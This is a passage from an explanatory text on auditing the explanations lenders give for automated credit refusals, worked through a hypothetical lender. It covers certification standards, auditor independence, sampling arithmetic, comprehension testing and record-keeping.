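The contract often determines who sees an audit report, so outsiders may never get the chance to read it. *Outsider Oversight* cites audits of companies' environmental and social records as a warning. The companies selected, paid or employed their auditors, and non-disclosure agreements kept the findings hidden unless the companies chose to release them.

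### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A certification body works under stricter rules than a firm hired for a single report. It audits an organisation against a published standard, which for AI is usually ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers the organisation's *management system*, meaning the policies, objectives and processes that govern how it develops, provides or uses AI. According to the final draft of a companion standard from ISO (2025), this system includes risk management, data quality, security, ethics and the validation of algorithms.

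In July 2025, ISO published the companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers themselves (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces them in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The general rules for certifiers recognise a two-year gap after such work as a safeguard. Two years would also be a sensible minimum for an internal auditor who had helped to build an explanation layer to wait before auditing it.

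Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people back to the responsible part of the management system. The requirements do not specifically include experience in testing explanations.

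Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without that material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. This rule is useful, but the certifier decides how much evidence is enough, and the client is paying for the certificate.

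Certification runs in three-year cycles, with a two-stage audit at the start, a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and recertification in the third. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. It must disclose a certificate's status and scope on request, but otherwise keeps the client's information confidential. Ruth could find out that Larkfield held a certificate, but she couldn't read the auditors' findings.

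Even a well-run certification would not show that her letter was right. Suppose Larkfield's procedure requires staff to review the table of phrases whenever the model changes. The certifier reads the procedure, inspects the records of each review, looks at ten letters and finds no problems. If 1% of all letters contain a false reason, a random sample of ten will include no such letters about 90% of the time. Reading every letter still would not reveal a fault in the SHAP method itself.

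Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate has to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. NABCB also reproduces a note that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". According to Davis and colleagues, auditors in the aerospace industry test evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement for the whole aircraft system needs a test of the whole system. The same principle would help here, because it would require any claim about letters to be supported by tests on the letters themselves.

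### Regulators, audit offices and outsiders

A regulator does not need the organisation's permission to investigate. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can audit a controller, order changes and, for breaches of people's rights, impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act has its own authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and of systems integrated into very large platforms and search engines. The office can demand information and inspect systems remotely or on site. It can also recover its costs when it establishes a breach, so its income does not depend on companies hiring it again.

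A national authority would normally oversee a bank's specialised credit model. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain information about the model through that authority, which should respond without undue delay, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. The weakness of regulators is that they cannot examine every organisation, so most lenders can expect their explanations to go unexamined in any given year.

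National audit offices examine government, so they can audit a benefits agency but not Larkfield. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues at the Netherlands Court of Audit, describes how the office obtained dozens of algorithms from ministries and agencies by asking for them. The office wrote its own audit framework and tried it on three algorithms that substantially affected citizens, ranging from simple decision trees to facial recognition. It published its report in January 2021. The staff found that an algorithm is rarely separate from the surrounding IT processes, and they recommend audit teams that combine several kinds of expertise. Such an office usually cannot fine anyone, but an agency may find its published findings hard to ignore.

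Researchers and campaign groups can criticise a system without anyone's approval, but they have no right to see it. They can collect letters refusing credit and compare them with the applicants' credit files. If a letter cites a missed payment that isn't in the file, they have found a fault without seeing the model. But they usually cannot tell whether a plausible reason was the real one. Some can also challenge a system in court. Several Dutch organisations did this with SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, and a court in The Hague agreed that it breached European law.

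### The dispute over independence

Critics of internal checks argue that an organisation has too much to gain from a favourable result. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing is insufficient and easily becomes "safety-washing", a show of safety with little substance. They prefer external audits but argue that these need credible standards and that industry cannot credibly write its own.

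The argument for using insiders is that they know the system and have access to it. In the review by Davis and colleagues, developers took part in 46.6% of the audits, especially those that needed access to the data or the model. An outsider might spend a week working out why Larkfield's software skips a reason that the engineer who wrote it could explain in five minutes. But the engineer may also have a motive to excuse the omission, so the auditor still has to check the answer against the records.

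An outside auditor paid by the client still has a conflict of interest. ISO classes certification as a "third-party" activity even though the client pays for it. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 a year from auditing Larkfield and finds that 400 letters omitted a borderline fifth reason. Since the law sets no threshold, the firm can honestly call the omission immaterial, and it has a financial reason to do so. A firm with a reputation for strictness may lose the client to a competitor.

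*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep auditors independent of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, contracts would be standardised so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation, and for research into other ways of paying auditors. It covers the safety and security of AI companies, but the same incentives apply to a lender and the firm that audits the letters explaining its decisions.

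Certifiers can already have a supervisor of this kind. Each EU member state has one national accreditation body, which, according to European Accreditation, assesses the competence and integrity of organisations that certify, test or inspect. A consultancy that sells an "AI audit" outside such a scheme may have nobody checking its work.

Others would change who chooses or pays the auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. This seems better suited to large accidents than to explanations. A person given a false reason for a refusal may never discover that it is false, let alone claim damages, so an insurer would have little reason to look for false explanations.

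*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue for government-mandated audits by professional auditors. Professional firms bring standards and experience, but *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, which studies audits of online platforms, warns that these firms' standardised methods, subcontracting and tight timelines could weaken more ambitious technical work. The danger for explanations is that a firm counts letters and checks dates, which it knows how to do, but never tests whether the reasons given are faithful.

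How much independence an audit needs depends partly on the question. Larkfield's own staff can check whether a letter went out within 30 days, because anyone can repeat the check and get the same answer. Deciding what counts as a principal reason, or how many wrong letters are too many, takes judgement, and someone with a stake in the result may be lenient. Larkfield's engineers can therefore extract the records and rerun the software, as long as someone who does not report to Larkfield's management picks the sample and sets the thresholds.

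## How does such an audit run from start to finish?

An audit of explanations starts with a list of systems and ends with a check that the organisation has corrected its mistakes. Two public bodies have set out methods for much of the work in between. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) contains a framework of questions for auditing government algorithms. The UK's ICO has a guide to its AI audits, and its auditors fill in standard working papers. Both methods cover explanations along with security, data quality and many other topics, but neither is enough to establish whether Ruth Hale's letter was right, so an auditor of Larkfield would have to add several tests.

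### Listing the systems and fixing the criteria

The Dutch auditors asked ministries to name the most important algorithms they used to make predictions or to decide what to do. Almost no ministry had a complete list, and the ministries disagreed about what counted as an algorithm. The auditors did not check whether the answers were complete. A self-reported list is likely to leave out software that its owners don't think of as making decisions.

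At Larkfield, the auditor can reduce this risk by starting from the decisions. US lenders must notify people when they refuse them credit or worsen their terms, so the auditor lists every way Larkfield does either and asks which software contributed. This might reveal a program that lowers card limits overnight, which the credit team never mentioned because another department runs it.

If the list is too long to audit in full, the auditor has to choose what to audit. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to pick nine algorithms from nine organisations. The ICO looks at complaints, reported data breaches, press coverage and the number of people who might suffer harm. Complaints are a weak guide to bad explanations, because few people can tell that a plausible reason is false. The number of people affected and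 the seriousness of the decision are safer starting points.

The auditor then needs criteria. The Dutch framework sorts its questions into five perspectives: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls (such as who can access or change the system), and ethics. Ethics has no questions of its own and is covered within the other four. The auditor starts with seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data and whether it advises staff or acts alone. The answers determine which detailed questions apply.

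Each detailed question is paired with a risk. The table lists the questions most relevant to explanations, with examples of what an auditor might request from Larkfield.

| Perspective | Risk | Question in the Dutch framework | Evidence to request from Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Nobody can easily explain how the algorithm works | "Is the algorithm explainable", and has anyone tried to balance this against performance? | Tests of simpler models that Larkfield or its provider considered |
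| Model and data | Nobody can trace why the designers made their choices | "Has a record been made of the reasons underlying the choices" in design and implementation? | A memo on why the average applicant is the baseline for the reasons |
| Model and data | People don't know that they are dealing with an algorithm, or what its limits are | Have outsiders learned how the model operates, including "what it can and cannot do"? | The web page and letters that mention the model |
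| Privacy | The organisation breaches the GDPR | Are the logic and the data "sufficiently clear to data subjects"? | Answers to access requests, and any tests of whether people understood them |
| Privacy | The organisation breaches the GDPR | Can the people whose data it uses tell how the algorithm affects them? | The notice that applicants see before they apply |

An auditor can use these questions to decide what to examine, but still needs a more specific test than "sufficiently clear" to pass or fail a letter. Norway's audit office, which drew on the Dutch framework for its own *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, notes that the Dutch questions also cover simpler algorithms and do not focus on machine learning. For a model like Larkfield's, the auditor has to add criteria for the explanation method.

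The most important of these is a definition of a wrong letter. For Larkfield, the auditor might count a letter as wrong if it gives a reason that was not among the four that raised the applicant's score most, leaves out one of those four, or describes one with the wrong phrase. A refusal with no letter would also count. The auditor should write the definition down before opening any files, to avoid the temptation to excuse a borderline error because it threatens the result.

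### Following one case and testing the design

An ICO audit begins with an introductory meeting to agree the scope. The ICO lists thirteen possible areas, including transparency, individual rights and human review, so a reader needs to know which areas an audit covered before concluding anything about explanations. The auditors then read policies, technical specifications, privacy notices and risk assessments, and may meet key staff to judge whether the safeguards would work as designed.

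The auditors then hold interviews and walkthroughs, in person or by video. For the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors spoke to privacy and technical staff at companies that develop or provide hiring tools. They also inspected design documents, system specifications and management information. They looked at the same areas in each company so that they could compare the results.

The organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors. This saves time, but it also lets managers steer the auditors towards their best-informed staff. At Larkfield, the auditor should ask to speak to whoever answered the phone last Tuesday as well as the head of compliance.

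The auditor should also choose the case for the walkthrough. If it is Ruth's, the auditor starts with her application and follows it through the score, the reasons, the wording, the letter, her phone call and the human review, asking for the record at each step. One case can't show how often letters are wrong, but it can show the auditor how the process works in practice, which may differ from the manual's description.

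The walkthrough should include what Ruth learned before she was refused. According to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO expects employers that automate hiring decisions to inform candidates when they first collect data, when a candidate asks for access, and when they make the automated decision. Following one candidate through these stages can expose gaps between organisations. In one ICO recruitment audit, the tool provider's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the provider's.

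For every point where the process could fail, the auditor asks what would prevent or catch the failure. At Larkfield, the auditor asks who updates the table of phrases, what happens if the explanation software crashes, and whether the letter template has room for four long reasons. The auditor can test some of these safeguards directly. If the model has 30 inputs, the auditor could run 30 invented applications through a copy of the system, each designed to make a different input the main reason for refusal, and check that the right phrase comes out each time. This also tests the phrases Larkfield rarely uses, which a sample of real letters could easily miss.

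### What the two published methods leave untested

The ICO's working papers have columns for documentation, interviews and testing, so its auditors can go beyond paperwork. But the suggested evidence for transparency consists of documents such as privacy notices, terms of use, contracts and data-flow maps, which explain the processing in general but don't explain why Larkfield refused Ruth. The guide provides for testing controls only "where appropriate".

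Neither method requires the auditor to recompute the reasons given to a particular person, to read enough individual explanations to estimate how many are wrong, or to ask recipients what they understood. The ICO comes closest to asking recipients, with a control on whether the organisation has tested how well people can interpret its explanations, but the organisation does that testing itself.

Larkfield could therefore have a clear privacy notice, a well-kept design file and staff who answer questions well, and still send thousands of wrong letters. To find them, the auditors have to check a sample of the letters it sent.

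### How many letters to read

The auditor should draw the sample from Larkfield's list of refusals instead of its archive of letters. If a batch job stalled and 500 people never got a letter, the archive will have no record of them. The sample also has to be random, with every refusal equally likely to be chosen, because the later arithmetic depends on it.

Suppose that exactly 5% of the letters are wrong. A letter picked at random then has a 0.95 chance of being right. The chance that two are both right is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all right is

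0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

If 5% of the letters were wrong, an auditor who checked 59 of them would find no errors slightly less than one time in twenty. If more than 5% were wrong, this would happen even less often. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 letters can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. Checking 58 letters is not quite enough, because the chance of finding no errors would be 5.1%.

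For a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299 letters, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the right number, 60 letters for 5% and 300 for 1%. The total number of letters hardly matters when it is large, so a lender with 400,000 refusals would need about the same sample as Larkfield.

| Limit on wrong letters | Errors allowed in the sample | Letters to read | Wrong letters a year at Larkfield if the rate is at the limit |
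|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 400 |

The limit deserves some thought because a clean sample of 59 is compatible with almost 2,000 people a year receiving wrong letters, as the last column shows. If 1% of letters were wrong, the auditor would draw a clean sample, and so miss the problem, about 55% of the time.

Auditors in other fields often accept limits in this range. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general's office of the US housing department, treats an exception rate of 5% to 10% as tolerable, although it expects the sample itself to contain no exceptions. For 95% confidence and a 5% limit, it sets a minimum sample of 65, slightly more than the exact calculation requires, and adds that this figure does not replace professional judgement. A 5% limit may be reasonable for missing paperwork, but it is harder to defend when each error gives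 somebody a false reason for being refused a loan.

#### What happens when the auditor finds an error

If one of the 59 letters is wrong, the auditor can still draw a conclusion, but only that fewer than about 8% of all letters are wrong. An auditor who expects an occasional error should read 93 letters from the start. If 5% of letters were wrong, the chance of finding at most one error in 93 would be just under 5% (about 0.8% for none and 4.2% for exactly one).

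The auditor has to choose between the two plans before seeing any results. Suppose the auditor reads 59 letters, finds one error, reads another 34, finds no more, and passes Larkfield. One error in 93 letters is also a pass under the second plan, but here Larkfield has had two chances to pass: a clean first 59, or a single error followed by a clean 34. If 5% of its letters were wrong, it would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

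Published tables cover larger numbers of errors. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from a guide by the American accountants' institute, shows that for a sample of 300, the upper limit is 1.0% with no errors, 1.6% with one and 2.6% with three. For other combinations, R Documentation's *nAuditAttr* describes a free function that calculates the minimum sample size.

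The auditor must also count the same unit throughout. Four reasons in one letter are not four independent draws, because a single fault in the applicant's data could affect all of them. Fifteen letters containing 60 reasons in total are therefore much weaker evidence than 60 letters. The simplest approach is to count letters and treat a letter as wrong if any of its reasons is wrong.

#### Rare groups

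Suppose Larkfield sends 800 of its 40,000 letters (2%) in Spanish, using a separate table of phrases. A random sample of 59 letters will contain about one Spanish letter on average, and 30% of the time it will contain none. If every Spanish letter were wrong and all the others were right, the overall error rate would be 2%, which is within the 5% limit. The statement about Larkfield's letters as a whole would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone who received one in Spanish.

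The auditor can fix this by drawing a separate sample of about 59 Spanish letters. Any other group whose letters go through a different step also needs its own sample, such as applicants with very short credit histories or those a loan officer refused after they had passed the score. Each group adds to the cost, so the auditor should use the walkthrough to find where the process branches.

When combining separate samples, the auditor should weight each group's error rate by its share of all letters. Suppose Spanish letters make up 2% of the total, and 6 of 59 sampled Spanish letters are wrong while all 59 English ones are right. The best estimate of the error rate is then about 10% among Spanish speakers and 0.2% overall, and the report should give both. Pooling the samples without weighting would give 6 out of 118, or about 5%, which is far too high for the overall rate.

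Auditors can also pick letters that look suspicious, such as those sent just after a model update. In its recruitment report, the ICO suggests that providers use both random and risk-based reviews of their tools' outputs. A targeted sample is often the quickest way to find faults, but the auditor can't use it to estimate how common they are.

### Repeating the steps

For each refusal in the sample, the auditor compares the inputs with the application and credit file, scores them with the model version in use on the day of the decision, and runs the explanation method again. The auditor then looks up the phrases that correspond to the results, compares them with the letter, and checks when the letter was sent. These steps catch a wrong input, a wrong phrase or a late letter. Checking whether the explanation method is faithful to the model requires separate technical tests.

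Sometimes the auditor cannot repeat the steps. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that one of the three algorithms it tested did not store the data it used, to comply with privacy law. An outside supplier had checked the data before the algorithm ran, but the auditors could not check it afterwards.

A mismatch can occur even when Larkfield made no mistake. The auditor may have loaded the wrong model version, or the method may rely on random draws, as LIME does, and return slightly different reasons each time. If the method is random, the auditor should obtain the original random settings or run it many times to see how often it produces the reasons in the letter. If only 60 of 100 runs produce them, Larkfield has a problem even though it sent exactly what its software produced.

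Once the auditor has confirmed an error, finding its cause is more useful than estimating how many people it affected. Suppose one letter in the sample gives "too many recent applications" as the reason when the input was the number of open accounts. The fault is in the table that matches inputs to phrases, so everyone whose letter relied on that entry received the wrong reason. The auditor can search the decision log for that entry and find all of them, say 340 people.

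### Testing what recipients understand

Ruth can still misunderstand a letter that has passed every check so far. The ICO expects organisations to explain AI in everyday language, tell people how to challenge a result, and assess whether people understand what they read. The recruitment report suggests running user tests, focus groups or surveys, or tracking when candidates open the information. Tracking is easy, but it shows only that somebody opened a page.

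A better test is to give people the letter and ask three questions:

1. What drove the decision?
2. What would change it?
3. How would you contest it?

People should answer in their own words, because a multiple-choice list gives away the possible reasons. Asking whether the letter was clear doesn't test understanding, since a reader can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it. An invented case is also better than people's own refusals, because applicants who already know that they missed a payment might give the right answer without learning it from the letter. The participants should still resemble Larkfield's applicants in age, education and first language. Two people can then mark the answers separately against a key written in advance.

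The second question is the hardest to mark. Suppose 60 people read Ruth's letter and 40 of them say that she would get the loan if she paid down her cards. This is a natural conclusion, since the letter lists card balances first. But card balances account for only part of the gap between her score and the cut-off, so the auditor has to run the model with lower balances to check whether those readers are right. If the loan would still be refused, the letter has misled two-thirds of its readers, even though every reason it gives is true.

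Whether this is a failure depends on the criterion. US Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal but not advice on how to reverse it, so for a US letter the auditor might only recommend a clearer sentence. Under the GDPR, people must be able to understand a decision well enough to contest it, so the same result would be more serious. The third question is the easiest to mark because the auditor only has to check whether the letter leads people to the right contact.

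Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, used similar open questions in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately built a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and asked whether they trusted it and how they thought it worked. At first, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow or the background, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that influenced the prediction, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted it.

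This is good evidence that an explanation can help people see what drives a model. But the same students answered twice, with no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. They also knew far more about machine learning than most loan applicants do, and a highlighted patch of snow is easier to understand than a phrase about credit utilisation. Larkfield therefore could not use the result as evidence that its own letters work.

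### Simple or complete?

The companies in the ICO's recruitment audits consistently reported a trade-off between transparency and understandability. Technical detail can make an explanation look more transparent but harder to follow. Damen and colleagues find a similar pattern among explanation methods. They rate SHAP low for clarity and high for the amount of information it conveys. They give the opposite ratings to permutation feature importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when the values of one input are shuffled.

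An auditor can measure this trade-off. Suppose Larkfield has a short letter with four reasons and a long one that also lists every input and its effect. The auditor randomly assigns 100 people to read each version. With the short letter, 80 can name the main reason, but only 30 realise that income also counted. With the long letter, 55 can name the main reason and 60 know about income. The choice between the letters depends on what the law requires them to convey to the reader.

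Larkfield may not have to choose between a short letter and a fuller account, because the ICO recommends presenting information in layers. The short letter could lead to the fuller account for those who want it. The auditor should then test both layers and check that they agree. The short version must also make sense alone, because many people will never open the other. It should include any fact that would change what a reader does next, such as the deadline for requesting a review.

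Simplifying an explanation may take more than cutting words. In one of the Dutch cases, the legislation listed the variables the algorithm used, but in language that was hard to follow. Officials turned it into a list of frequently asked questions and a video clip, an extra effort that the Netherlands Court of Audit noted. Asking a few dozen citizens the three questions would have shown whether the new versions worked.

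### The reviewer also needs an explanation

The loan officer who reviews Ruth's case also needs an explanation of her score, but for a different purpose. Ruth wants to know why she was refused and what to do about it, while the officer has to judge whether the model got it wrong. The officer therefore needs to see the inputs, where they came from, and how reliable the model is for cases like Ruth's. Damen and colleagues recommend including information about the model's performance in explanations, and training the staff who handle complaints to understand those explanations.

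More explanation does not always lead to better review. One of the algorithms in the Dutch audit flagged problem applications to assessors without giving the reason. The agency withheld it deliberately because it wanted assessors to investigate for themselves instead of accepting the result. That worry is reasonable, but an assessor who doesn't know why the system flagged a case can't tell the applicant either, and may spend an hour looking in the wrong place.

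The ICO's *Human review* warns that a review may be meaningless if reviewers trust the system too much or cannot interpret it. It suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers contribute anything meaningful. At Larkfield, the auditor could copy 200 old files, plant an error in 20 of them, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, and show the model's reasons to only half the reviewers. If those reviewers caught 6 of the 20 errors and the others caught 14, the explanations would be making the review worse.

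Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the auditor should also look at their ordinary work. The ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, and to give reviewers training, authority and a manageable caseload. A low override rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking it properly. If reviewers catch most planted errors in the test but almost never change a result in practice, the auditor should find out how much time they have for each file.

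### From findings to follow-up

The auditor then decides which problems matter most. The ICO's working papers rate each control green, yellow, amber or red, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, a template for auditors, gives each recommendation one of four priorities. Urgent recommendations address a clear and immediate risk to the organisation's ability to comply with the law. High-priority ones need action at the earliest opportunity. Medium-priority ones can take longer or cover areas where some safeguards are already in place, and low-priority ones improve controls that mostly work.

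These definitions centre on the organisation's compliance. For explanations, the auditor should also consider how many people each fault affected and whether they can still do anything about it. A wrong phrase sent to 340 people is more pressing than a policy document without a date, even if both breach the same rule. It is more serious still if the phrase led some of them to miss the deadline for a review.

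The ICO typically issues a draft report 10 to 15 working days after the audit. The organisation must accept, partially accept or reject each recommendation, and draw up an action plan stating who will do the work, how and when. The ICO then completes the report but publishes only an executive summary, without the detailed findings. It acknowledges that a three-to-five-day inspection "cannot be deemed to be conclusive". In its report template, it also warns against comparing one report with another, because the auditors tailor the scope to each organisation.

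A report on Larkfield's letters should state how the auditor defined a wrong letter, which months the sample covered, who selected it, how many letters the auditor read and how many were wrong. If the auditor read 299 letters and found two errors, he or she could report with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.1% of the letters from those months were wrong, which is more exact than writing that they "were generally accurate".

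Follow-up is easy to neglect once everyone has agreed what to do. In the recruitment audits, the companies fully accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations and partially accepted the rest. The ICO later returned to certain companies where significant risks remained and reviewed their evidence. It confirmed that they had worked towards implementing its recommendations, which does not show that the problems were gone.

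At Larkfield, the auditor should first check that the company has corrected the table of phrases and written to the 340 people who received the wrong reason. The auditor should then draw a new random sample from letters sent after the correction, since the fix may have introduced another fault, and rerun the comprehension test if the wording has changed much. If Larkfield has since replaced the model, the original sample is no longer evidence about its current letters, and the auditor has to start again from the walkthrough.

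## What records must exist before an audit can succeed?

An auditor can test Larkfield's records by picking one old letter, such as the refusal Larkfield posted to Ruth Hale on 15 April 2026, and asking staff to recompute its reasons from stored records. If they get the same four reasons today, the auditor can check each step that led to them. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the reasons in the letter are the ones the software produced.

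The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, part of the official commentary on US record-keeping rules, contains a similar test. A lender need not keep a paper copy of a notice if it "can regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner". But if Larkfield's archive rebuilds Ruth's letter each time someone opens it, the auditor will be comparing one recomputation with another, and the two may agree even though Ruth received something different. Larkfield therefore needs a copy of the letter it sent as well as everything required to recompute it.

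### What it takes to reproduce a letter

The log must hold Ruth's input values as they were on the day of the decision. She may have paid off a card since then, so recomputing from her current file could give a lower score and different reasons. If Larkfield corrects the missed payment that wasn't hers, it should keep the old value, which the model used, alongside the new one and the date of the change.

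The auditor also needs the model version, stored as a file that still runs, and the original score and cut-off. If the stored inputs and model give a score of 27% instead of the original 31%, one of them is wrong, and the auditor has no reason to recompute the reasons until the error is found. The cut-off needs its own entry because a lender can change it without changing the model.

For the explanation method, the name "SHAP" is not enough. The auditor needs its settings and its reference data, the group of applicants with whom the software compares Ruth. In April, the average risk in this group was 12%. Suppose Larkfield updates the group in July, and the new applicants have spent less time in their jobs, which raises the average to 14%. Ruth's short time in her job now looks less unusual, so its contribution falls from 4 points to 2:

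April: 31 = 12 + 9 + 6 + 4 + 3 − 3

July: 31 = 14 + 9 + 6 + 2 + 3 − 3

Her data, the model and the score haven't changed, but recent credit applications now count for more than time in the job. If she had a fifth factor worth 2.5 points in place of some smaller ones, time in the job would drop out of the top four. An auditor using the July group would then wrongly conclude that her letter was false.

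If the method relies on random draws, the log must also include the random seed, the number used to start them. The same seed and software normally produce the same draws.

The records must also include the version of the phrase table, the text sent and any human action. Larkfield may have corrected a phrase since April, or a loan officer may have changed the result. Ordinary logs often record human action poorly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. A log that records only a click on "confirm" does not show what the reviewer saw or had the power to change.

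The table shows two possible log entries for Ruth's refusal.

| Item | Complete entry | Entry that only looks complete |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refusal 88213, 14 April 2026, 10:42 | Refusal 88213, 14 April 2026, 10:42 |
| Inputs | Every value the model received, with its source and date | Link to Ruth's customer record |
| Model | Version 4.2.1, stored as a file | "Production model" |
| Score and cut-off | 31%; refuse above 20% | 31%; "above cut-off" |
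| Explanation method | SHAP, software version and all settings, 2,000 samples | "SHAP" |
| Reference data | Fixed set R-2026-01, average 12% | "Average applicant" |
| Random seed | 51877 | "Default" |
| Contributions | Card balances +9, missed payment +6, time in job +4, recent applications +3, income −3 | Names of the top four factors |
| Wording | Phrase table 17 | "Standard phrases" |
| Text sent | Copy of the letter posted on 15 April | Template number |
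| Human action | 6 May: reviewer 204 removed the missed payment, reran the model (26%), upheld the refusal and wrote to Ruth with new reasons | "Reviewed: yes" |

Someone checking for blank fields would pass both entries, but most fields in the entry on the right refer to things Larkfield will later change, such as the production model and Ruth's customer record.

At 20 kilobytes each, the fuller entries for all 40,000 refusals would take up only 800 megabytes a year. Larkfield can store each model, reference set and phrase table once and record its version number in each relevant entry.

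### What the law requires organisations to record

The EU AI Act is much less specific. Article 12, which applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A provider of credit models could argue that its logs need not contain reasons for refusals. An authority might reply that a system with such effects on people needs more traceability.

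Guidance covers some of the records an audit needs. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, lists attributes that logs often contain, including the model version and configuration, the inputs and their source, and the outputs. The guide is not binding, and its list has no separate item for the explanation a person receives. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests giving unique identifiers to datasets and to the run that produced a model, which would help an auditor trace a model version back to its training data.

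Standards may eventually settle more of the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European counterpart was still out for comment. The German engineering association VDE says in *EU AI Act* that the draft international standard covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions, but has no fixed format. An organisation could follow it and still leave out the reference data.

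The Act also requires the provider to keep technical documentation. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and changes over the system's lifetime. It also includes test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. An auditor can use these records to find out which version was current in April and whether anyone tested its explanations. But the documents describe the system rather than individual decisions such as Ruth's refusal, and they would not normally include Larkfield's own table of phrases.

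In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*. If software makes the decision using only items that staff entered from the application, the lender may keep just those items. The rule does not mention explanation settings or random seeds, so a lender could keep every required record and still be unable to recompute the reasons.

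### How long the records must last

The AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions under EU governance rules keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, so an auditor of an EU bank also has to check that law for the retention period.

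A dispute can last far longer than six months. CK, the Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10 contract, was still seeking an adequate explanation in 2025, six years after the credit agency first lost in court. An organisation that treats six months as the normal period may no longer have the logs it needs to explain a decision by the time somebody complains. "Appropriate" is better read as meaning that logs should last at least as long as people can realistically challenge the decision.

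In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit records for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That was enough when people had two years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but they now have five, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, last checked in June 2026, still sets the limit at five years from the violation, with exceptions if the authorities bring a case within that time.

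For Ruth's letter, a six-month minimum would end on 15 October 2026. The 25-month period ends on 15 May 2028, but she could sue over the letter until April 2031. Lenders must keep records for longer once they know of an investigation or have received notice of a lawsuit, but this rule doesn't help if Larkfield deletes the records in 2028 and Ruth sues in 2030. Larkfield should keep its decision logs for at least five years and a few months, to allow for claims filed near the deadline.

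Technical documentation must be kept longer than records of individual decisions. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An auditor could therefore have a full description of a model but no record of the people who were refused when it was used.

### Keeping personal data without keeping it forever

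The GDPR allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their purposes require. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. For privacy reasons, one of the Dutch algorithms in the previous section did not store its data, so auditors could not check the data.

An organisation can avoid this by deciding in advance why it needs the log and for how long. Handling complaints and defending legal claims are more convincing reasons to keep records than the chance that they might prove useful. Names and addresses can go in a separate file, linked by a code, so that most staff and auditors never see whose refusal they are examining. The data is still not anonymous, because Larkfield can link the two files. AESIA advises organisations to authorise and document every deletion, and to keep records involved in legal proceedings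 until somebody authorises their deletion.

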